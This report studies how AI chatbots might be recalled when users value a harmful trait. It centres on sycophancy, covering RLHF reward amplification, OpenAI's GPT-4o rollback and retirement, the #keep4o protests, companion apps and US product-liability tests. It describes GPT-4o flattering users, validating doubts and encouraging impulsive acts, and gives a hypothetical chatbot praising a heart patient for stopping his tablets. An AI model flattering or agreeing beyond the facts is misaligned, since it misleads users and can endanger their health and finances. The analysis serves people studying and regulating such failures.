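# Recalling AI models when users value the harmful trait

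## What a recall is and how it applies to an AI model

A product recall is an action to correct, replace or take back a product that has already reached its users. Makers of cars, medicines and toys carry out recalls routinely, either voluntarily or under a government order. Recalls normally assume that users want the fault fixed, as the owner of a car with bad brakes does. This assumption fails for some faults of AI chatbots. The clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Many users like it. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed its model GPT-4o, which critics had faulted for sycophancy, some users protested. A recall in such a case takes away something users would choose to keep, and the procedures that work for brakes give little guidance on whether or how to do that.

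Recall is the broadest of the terms used here because it covers repair as well as removal. Withdrawal means ending the supply of a product or model. A carmaker that withdraws a car stops selling it, but the cars already sold stay on the road. Withdrawing a model that runs on the company's own servers also ends existing use, because every answer comes from those servers. A rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after a GPT-4o update proved too flattering, an episode it describes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Retirement is a company's planned and permanent removal of a model from a service, for any reason. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls over AI models in use, OpenAI's routine is to send an email and add an entry to a public page, then allow a transition period. Because a retirement doesn't require a defect, a company can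 remove a troublesome model without conceding that anything was wrong with it.

The EU AI Act draws the lines a little differently. Its *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once "deployers" have it. A withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a chatbot that people already use is therefore a recall under the Act, whatever the company calls it. But the term "deployer" excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition of a recall fits a chatbot that businesses also use, but it fits rather badly for a companion app that only private people use.

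### An ordinary car recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, describes its procedure in a booklet for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*. A driver whose accelerator sticks can file a complaint by telephone or online, and the agency enters it in a public database under the make, model, year and part. Technical staff then weigh the number and severity of similar complaints against the number of vehicles built and their years on the road. They look for a trend, so no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. NHTSA treats a software problem the same way as a mechanical one if it presents an unreasonable risk.

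If the staff suspect a trend, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation asks the manufacturer for its records of crashes, injuries, warranty claims and part sales, and may run its own tests. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. The investigators must establish a safety defect, which the booklet explains as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a whole group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture, so one badly assembled car is not enough. If they believe they have found one, a panel of experts from across the agency reviews the case, and the manufacturer receives a letter requesting a recall.

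In most recalls, the manufacturer finds the defect itself and acts before the agency is involved. These recalls are called voluntary, but a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report and fix it. If a manufacturer disagrees with the agency, the agency may issue an order. The manufacturer can contest that order in federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof.

The manufacturer then writes by first-class mail to every registered owner, using names from state motor vehicle offices, to explain the hazard and how to get the fault corrected. It may repair the car, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation, and the owner of a car up to 15 years old pays nothing. Finally, the owner has to bring the car in. Some never do, so NHTSA tracks completion rates and recalls never expire.

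### The same steps for a model

A hosted chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the company can change or remove it for everyone at once. In a recall, the complaint may well come from a relative or a researcher, since the user is often content. Investigating is in one respect easier than with cars, because investigators can send thousands of test messages to the same model the public uses instead of sampling vehicles of different ages and mileages. The company can notify users by email and make the repair on its servers, so nobody has to bring anything in.

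*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five forms that change can take: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. The paper addresses catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and not all five measures carry over to sycophancy. Capping messages per hour, for example, would limit how much flattery users receive without making the model less sycophantic.

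On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two models of the AI company Anthropic. The company received the directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It had announced the shutdown by late that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. Amazon's cloud business, which resold the models, said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC (2026). The government was concerned about a way round the model's security safeguards, and Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such grounds. The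 models were back in under three weeks. A company could switch off a flattering model by the same means and as quickly as Anthropic did.

A car owner who likes her car as it is can ignore the recall letter, but the user of a hosted model can't opt out of a recall. This makes the recall of a hosted model far more complete than any car recall, and it may be part of the reason users who disagree object so loudly.

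The position is nearly the reverse with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) anyone can download and run. A complaint, an investigation and a finding of defect can go ahead as before, but the maker then has no register of owners to write to and no server to change. It can take the files down and publish a corrected version, but existing copies go on working. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) draws the same conclusion for systems that others build on released weights, and extends it to weights that leak. Once the weights are public, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the provider's usage policy is "a document,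 not a control", and volunteers can train a model's safeguards away in an afternoon. An open-weight recall therefore looks more like a car recall than a hosted one does, because it works only if owners cooperate. But the maker has no mailing list, and most owners probably won't cooperate if they like the fault.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Companies usually don't intend to build a chatbot that flatters its users. A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so its makers train it further on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters first compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The makers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring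 answers more often.

In an invented case, a user pastes in a plan for a café, writes that it will make a profit in its first year, and asks for an opinion. The plan leaves out the rent. One answer calls the idea inspiring and the forecast realistic. The other praises the menu but points out that the café loses money once the missing rent is included. Of a hundred raters, sixty choose the first answer, some because they missed the error and some because the second felt cold.

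Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what happens next. In the standard (Bradley-Terry) version of the reward model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model. A preference of 60 to 40 corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. In the idealised form of the third step, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the chatbot can give only the two café answers and starts by giving each half the time. After training, it gives the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time if β = 1 and 88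 per cent of the time if β = 5.

If sixty raters had preferred the correction instead, the flattering answer would have fallen to 12 per cent at β = 5. The overall effect on sycophancy therefore depends on how often reward models score agreement above correction when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user leans towards a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When they selected the best-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

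In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset collected by Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers. In a separate test, crowd-workers choosing between a persuasive endorsement of a misconception and a helpful correction mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began, so approval cannot be the only source.

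The most recent evidence further weakens the claim that people simply prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. In a newer dataset with raters from five countries, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. On Chatbot Arena, however, a website where the public votes on answers, voters favoured the more agreeable answer to mistaken moral and interpersonal claims by a margin of 23.4 percentage points.

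That exception matters for recalls because it involves real users choosing for themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, though the comparison was not designed to test it. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own messages with the thumbs-up button, and OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" of this kind in the update it rolled back. If that is right, some of the users who would lose the trait in a recall helped to create it by approving of it.

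Factors other than human approval can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI graders and got slightly more unwarranted agreement when the scoring rules stressed values such as supportiveness or social harmony than when they stressed the opposite. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. Without the profile, those models' rates ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent on the same test messages. This wide range makes it hard to argue that sycophancy is unavoidable in a chatbot, or that a company ordered to repair it would be unable to do so.

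### Malfunctions and behavioural defects

When a brake fails, the car no longer matches its design. An engineer can compare the broken part with the design drawing, and the driver knows at once that something is wrong. Nearly all of NHTSA's examples of safety defects are of this kind, such as steering parts that break, accelerators that stick, wheels that crack, and wipers that stop working.

A chatbot that calls the café forecast realistic is giving the kind of answer that training rewarded. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of the reward model to capture them. In this report, a fault like sycophancy is a behavioural defect, as distinct from a malfunction. A behavioural defect is a lasting tendency in how a model responds that creates an unreasonable risk of harm. It is a valued defect if many users want the tendency and would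 choose to keep it.

This difference disrupts the ordinary recall procedure at its first step, because the café owner is pleased and files no complaint. An investigator who reads the conversation may see nothing odd, since agreement is often the right response. The tendency shows only when someone checks the facts across many conversations. The investigator may also have no design specification to compare the model with, unless the company has written down how it should behave. OpenAI had done so, which helped it to call its own update a mistake.

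The line between the two kinds of fault is not perfectly sharp. NHTSA's list also includes fuel systems that leak because they are vulnerable in a crash, and the fault may lie in the design even if every part was made to specification. Regulators were therefore recalling products for bad design long before chatbots existed, though drivers had no wish to keep a leaking fuel system.

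## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the users who opposed it

Thousands of people wanted to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI rolled back an update to it, removed it, restored it, routed some of its conversations to other models and finally retired it. Users complained at the start of that period that the model flattered them too much, and at the end that OpenAI was taking it away, though these may well have been different users.

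### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with a mixture of reward signals for correctness, safety and popularity with users, among other things. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems, says that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

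OpenAI had tested the update before launch. It ran the model through fixed sets of questions and through safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users, and experienced staff chatted with it. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and looking at their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it. The results of the fixed tests were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the staff said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI put its users' approval ahead of a few testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it described within days as "the wrong call".

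A trial of this kind would catch a serious fault in most products, because users would notice it and give low ratings. Drivers would rate a car with bad brakes poorly, for example. But users who value a defect rate the product higher, so a company that relies on approval as its last check will tend to release the product with the defect. OpenAI's explanation of the training is only an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. Its account of the launch decision is easier to believe, since the company had little to gain by admitting that it had overruled its own testers.

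The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In the second, it promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

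Some users objected to the flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation. Others baited the model to see how far it would go. One user asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and it replied that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*.

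These complaints are hard to reconcile with the positive response from users in the A/B test. OpenAI says it didn't fully account for how people's interactions with the model change over time. Compliments that users like at first may annoy them within days. The small test group may also have had different tastes from the people who post screenshots. Either way, not all users love the trait, and some who enjoy a little of it may dislike a lot.

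The rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o, which was milder but, according to the Journal's report, still sycophantic. People fought to keep more or less this version in August.

### Removal and return in August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no notice period. When they reopened old conversations, a version of GPT-5 answered. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other programs send messages to OpenAI's models.

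OpenAI didn't present this as a recall. One aim of GPT-5 was to replace the confusing menu of models with a system that chose a suitable one for each message. But shortly before the change, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and it had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. The change therefore did much of what a recall for sycophancy would have done.

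Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users who had lost a way of working from users who felt bereaved. One user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, in a post that drew 10,000 upvotes. But a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable, according to *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025). Some of the anger was also about GPT-5 itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* recounts that GPT-5's automatic switch was sending messages to the wrong version in launch week, so users who found the new model worse than the old one may have been right for reasons unrelated to warmth.

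The next day, August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. On August 12 he extended this to all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also conceded that suddenly removing models that people "depended on in their workflows was a mistake". Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

### Rerouting, and retirement in February 2026

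After GPT-4o returned to the menu, users who chose it were soon no longer guaranteed an answer from it. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at more length before they answer.

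Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained near the end of the month that OpenAI had started testing the system, after what he called "strong reactions to 4o responses". His statement, which Willison reproduced, says that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress and covers much of what a devoted GPT-4o user might want to talk about. Such a user could still select GPT-4o but could be switched to another model during the conversations that mattered most to them.

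In late October, questions about GPT-4o swamped Altman's public Q&A livestream. He said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o, including a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that almost everyone had moved to them, with only 0.1 per cent of users still choosing GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. The announcement doesn't mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had also cited, in internal meetings, the difficulty of containing the model's potential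 for harmful outcomes. By then the company was also facing lawsuits over suicides and delusions among ChatGPT users, but it made no public finding that the model was defective.

OpenAI's announcement gives only the percentage, but many news stories turned the 0.1 per cent into 800,000 people. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* reaches that figure by taking 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's estimated 800 million weekly users. However, OpenAI's percentage referred to people who chose the model on a given day, so it should be applied to daily users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, used an estimate of 100 million daily users and got 100,000. The Journal wrote of hundreds of thousands.

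The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people wanted to keep the model. Use was low partly because OpenAI had limited the model to subscribers who paid at least $20 a month and made them select it in a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could use the model.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but OpenAI gave users 15 days. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one calling for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". Some pointed out that the model would disappear on the day before Valentine's Day. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. On February 17 it also withdrew the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o, though Wu notes that developers could still get a November 2024 snapshot that August.

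### What the protesters asked for

The protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and two studies have analysed what they wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first removal. Lai collected the English posts that carried the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025, a total of 1,482 from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of content. About 27 per cent of the posts (402) expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13 per cent (192) expressed practical dependence on it, usually for work; 93 posts expressed both. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the ten categories, so the percentages show how often people voiced each feeling, not how many of them had it.

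Wu collected 61,846 original posts that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts. Posting surged in August and rose higher still around the retirement in February. Because there were too many posts to read by hand, Wu wrote a codebook and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, apply it. The posts were clear enough to classify in 57,419 cases, and 22,879 of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to how OpenAI had treated it.

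| Reason | Posts | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 8,403 | 36.73% |
| Style of interaction and quality of answers | 7,002 | 30.60% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 6,691 | 29.25% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.18% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.19% |
| Personalised support and a shared working history | 2,597 | 11.35% |
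| Other | 365 | 1.60% |

A post could count under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. No single reason dominates. Flattery isn't among the reasons, but few people would cite it in a petition. The nearest category, style of interaction, covers naturalness, empathy and a grasp of context. Neither study can show how much of what these users valued was sycophancy and how much was warmth that a more honest model could also have. The Journal's reporters thought that the model's appeal and its dangers both came from its tendency to build emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. When OpenAI added warmth to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it was betting that it could keep the appeal without the dangers.

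Wu also recorded demands in 27,560 posts. In 46 per cent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond to them or take responsibility for its decisions, and in 42 per cent they asked for access to GPT-4o. In about a fifth, they objected to rerouting and other interventions in the model's behaviour, and in another fifth they wanted more control over which model they used. About 13 per cent of the posts contained complaints about the portrayal of GPT-4o users as addicted or deluded. Users sought compensation or similar redress in only 1.1 per cent, although a refund is a standard remedy in a car recall.

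Only 2.32 per cent of the classifiable posts (1,331) dealt mainly with alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Wu concludes that the protesters were disputing whether anything could replace GPT-4o, and the 28 per cent who gave the lack of an equivalent as a reason support this reading. But each post could have only one main theme, so a post that mentioned a rival model in passing didn't count. More importantly, users who had happily switched had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag called Keep4o, so the figure is almost useless for estimating how many GPT-4o users moved on.

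The same self-selection affects everything else in the two studies. Lai's accounts posted about four times each on average and Wu's about ten times, so a small number of committed people may account for much of the material. The automated coding also adds some uncertainty. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. Agreement between a human reader and the majority of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not yet checked the figures for demands and themes, including the 2.32 per cent, in this way.

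### Attachment: Replika and Soulmate

In psychology, attachment is a bond with someone a person turns to for comfort in distress, and whose loss is distressing. People formed such bonds with chatbots well before GPT-4o. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, describes an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts that users of the companion app Replika wrote between 2017 and 2021. The users sought comfort from their chatbots and drew encouragement from them, as attachment theory would predict. They also felt that the chatbot had needs of its own and that they had to look after it.

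Users who form an attachment form it to one particular character, so a more capable model does not console them. One poster in Lai's study had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". To this poster, GPT-5 seemed like someone else, even in the same app.

Replika had a similar dispute in 2023, and *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied it as a natural experiment. On February 3, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, including adults and paying subscribers. Chatbots that had engaged in it the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship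 with their chatbot, and many experienced the change as rejection by a partner. Users reacted so strongly that moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services.

On March 24, the company let users who had signed up before February 1 return to their old chatbots, including erotic role-play. Users who had joined later got only the restricted version. OpenAI similarly restored GPT-4o only to paying users in August 2025. Both companies gave the feature back to some of the people who missed it and kept it from most newcomers.

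After the Replika update, the share of posts about mental health in a Replika forum rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. This is better evidence than the testimony of upset users, because it compares the same forum before and after a sudden change. But it measures what people write about, not how ill they are, and such posts were rare even after the rise. De Freitas and colleagues think the harm came from users' belief that their original companion had gone and something else had replaced it.

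The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, and its users had about a week to prepare, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. For *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 of them open-ended questions shortly before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, some literally and some metaphorically. Banks told Scientific American that they understood the chatbot wasn't a real person but regarded their feelings about it as real. Soulmate didn't close because of a defect, so users can grieve this way even when no company or regulator has passed judgement on their companion.

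Most of the Soulmate users coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, while the Keep4o posters mostly protested. Lai attributes the difference to where people believe the companion resides. Users who think it consists of a character description and some shared memories can take it elsewhere, but those who think it exists only in GPT-4o need OpenAI to bring it back. Another, simpler explanation is that Soulmate was closing for good, whereas OpenAI was still in business and had already reversed its decision once within a day. By February 2026 some GPT-4o users were trying to build their own copies, so not all of them believed the companion couldn't be moved.

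The August 2025 reversal may have made the final loss harder, because it gave GPT-4o users good reason to think a removal could be reversed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined how people in five Reddit communities wrote about the end of a relationship with an AI companion. Those who thought the change was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

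A regulator can cause the same kind of loss deliberately. Sixth Tone reported that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features the day Chinese rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect in July 2026.

### Dependence and reactance

Lai uses "dependence" in a practical sense, to mean relying on the model to get something done. Some users had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and had built their prompts and routines around them. One, who ran a creative business with the model as a partner, called its removal without notice a huge blow. Such a user has lost time and perhaps income, and would probably accept a substitute that did the job as well, or enough notice to adapt. Neither would satisfy a user who was attached to the model. When Altman admitted to a mistake in August, he was referring to the disruption of workflows.

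Dependence and attachment often occur together. Someone who writes a novel with a chatbot every evening for a year, for example, may well come to regard it as a colleague. Nearly half of the posts in Lai's study that expressed dependence also expressed attachment. In Wu's study, 63 per cent of the posts that mentioned personalised support or a shared working history also appealed to trust and the relationship.

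Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in a 1966 theory, is resistance to the loss of a freedom. When people feel that someone is taking away an option, they try to get it back, often by protesting or looking for a way around the restriction. Because reactance arises when a change is imposed, a user who rarely opened GPT-4o could feel it, while a user who loved the model but gave it up by choice would not.

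Lai looked for signs of reactance in the wording of the posts. A program scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, with the top score for words such as "forced" or "imposed". It also recorded whether the post mentioned rights, consent or a say in decisions. Posts that described a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to use the language of rights as those that didn't, at 27.7 against 14.9 per cent. The increase was concentrated among the 31 posts with the top score, 16 of which (51.6 per cent) made claims about rights. Among all other posts, including the 41 that described a loss of choice less strongly, the rate was about 15 per cent. The language of grief and friendship showed no comparable pattern, which suggests that reactance and attachment are separate.

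This evidence is thin because sixteen posts are very few, and several could come from the same account. The two measures also come from the same text, and writing that a company "forced" a change on you is already close to complaining about your rights. Lai calls the result suggestive and claims only an association. Wu's much larger collection offers some independent support, though. Of the posts that appealed to users' rights, 34 per cent gave no other reason, the highest figure for any of the main categories, compared with 11 per cent for style of interaction. A fair number of people apparently objected to how OpenAI made the decision and did not mention what GPT-4o was like.

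Posting under the hashtag peaked around the February retirement, even though that came with two weeks' notice and a published explanation. This suggests that suddenness was not the main grievance about the August removal. Notice gives people time to rearrange their work, but it doesn't restore their choice. However, the removal was now permanent and the movement had had six months to organise, so the comparison can't establish how much reactance contributed.

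Reactance can occur even when the lost model has no special charm. OpenAI's August reversal also brought back o3, a model for reasoning tasks, and GPT-4.1. On August 2, a few days before GPT-5 came out, some 200 people in San Francisco attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had recently shut off. Taking away almost any familiar model is likely to upset somebody, so the number of people who protest a recall will overstate how many want to keep the fault.

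## When a trait that users want counts as a defect

A trait that users want can still be a legal defect. For decades, American courts have decided when a product that works as its maker intended is still too dangerous, mostly in suits by people it injured. These product-liability suits usually end in damages rather than recalls, and regulators apply their own standard of unreasonable risk. But the courts have reasoned in detail about dangerous traits that buyers know about and want, and plaintiffs' lawyers are now applying that reasoning to GPT-4o.

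### Two tests for a dangerous design

The rules come largely from the Restatements of Torts, which set out the law that state courts have developed. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements, and they become binding only when a court adopts them. Most states adopted section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965). Under that section, reproduced in CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a seller is liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took all possible care.

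Comment i, a note to the section, explains what "unreasonably dangerous" means, and courts turned the explanation into the consumer-expectations test. A product fails the test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. Good whiskey passes, although it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, because buyers are paying for the alcohol and know that it is dangerous. Good tobacco passes too, even if smoking is harmful. Whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil fails. A flattering chatbot could pass in the same way if everyone knows that chatbots flatter.

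In California, a design can be defective even if the product is as safe as consumers expect. In 1970 Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or outriggers, the side arms that steady a crane. The trial judge told the jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the defendants by ten votes to two. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, Tobriner (1978) reversed the judgment on behalf of the state's supreme court and held that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. It fails the consumer-expectations test if the product is less safe than consumers expect in any reasonably foreseeable use, and it fails what is usually called the risk-utility test if its benefits don't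 outweigh its dangers. In weighing these, jurors may consider how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and the consumer.

Tobriner treated consumers' expectations as a minimum standard, so a product that meets them can still be defective. The court had already held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though anyone could see the hole. Consumers may also expect too little because they don't know how safe the product could be. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, since the manufacturer holds most of the technical evidence.

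The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which supersedes section 402A, is less favorable to plaintiffs. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The rule is controversial because the plaintiff apparently has to identify the alternative. Texas also requires plaintiffs to prove that a safer alternative existed. A family suing over GPT-4o in Texas would therefore have to show what safer design OpenAI should have used, whereas in California they can leave OpenAI to justify the design it chose.

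### Applying the tests to sycophancy

Section 402A covers only physical harm to people and property, so a café owner who loses his savings after a chatbot praises his forecast has no claim under it. Much of the harm sycophancy might do, such as a bad investment or a prolonged family quarrel, is outside this branch of law, even if it comes from the same tendency that can lead to physical harm. Suppose instead that a man with a heart condition tells a chatbot that he feels wonderful and has decided to stop taking his tablets. The chatbot congratulates him on listening to his body. He stops, and a month later he has a heart attack.

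An ordinary user probably expects a chatbot to make mistakes, and a notice in ChatGPT warns of them. Since the April 2025 update, many users have also heard that chatbots flatter. But a sycophantic model errs towards whatever the user already wants to do, while ordinary mistakes could go either way. Few people would expect that bias in a product they consult about their health, so a jury could well find that the product fell short of ordinary expectations.

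Even if flattery is as familiar as drunkenness, as OpenAI could argue, it is harder for the user to detect. A drinker knows which glass holds the whiskey and roughly how many he has had, but the man with the heart condition can't tell whether the chatbot's approval is earned, because earned and unearned approval look the same on the screen. He could check by presenting the opposite plan in a new chat or by asking a doctor, but a satisfied user has little reason to do either. He may know that chatbots flatter in general but not that this one is flattering him now, so he is more like someone who bought the bottle with fusel oil in it than like an ordinary drinker.

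But general awareness will keep growing, which will strengthen OpenAI's reply. Under comment i alone, a company would become less liable as its product's reputation got worse. Tobriner rejected that result, which is why the risk-utility test matters so much when users want the trait.

For that test, the safer design is a model that has the same manner but gives the same assessment whatever the user hopes to hear. There is reasonable evidence that this design is feasible. At least one of the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared almost never gave unwarranted agreement, and OpenAI's rollback quickly made GPT-4o milder. Neither fact proves that OpenAI could have built a GPT-4o with all of its appeal and none of its sycophancy in May 2024. That date could matter under the Third Restatement, which requires a product to be defective when the company sells or distributes it, but a California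 jury may judge the design with hindsight.

More testing, some retraining and perhaps a delayed launch would probably be a modest expense for a company of OpenAI's size. The loss to users is harder to assess. They would lose the pleasure of unearned approval, and a few might lose encouragement that would have got them started on something worthwhile. A crude repair could do more damage, because much of the agreement that raters prefer is agreement with people who are right, and a model that learned to contradict everyone would be less useful. The defendants in Barker similarly argued that seat belts would trap an operator who needed to jump.

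The injuries to weigh against these losses can be fatal, but nobody knows how common they are. The risk-utility argument looks strong in the heart patient's case, because an honest answer about the tablets would have deprived him of almost nothing of value. It would be weaker for a user whose only complaint is that the chatbot overpraised her poems. In either case the plaintiff must also prove that the design caused the harm, and the heart patient may have meant to stop taking his tablets anyway.

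### Warmth, requested flattery and delusion

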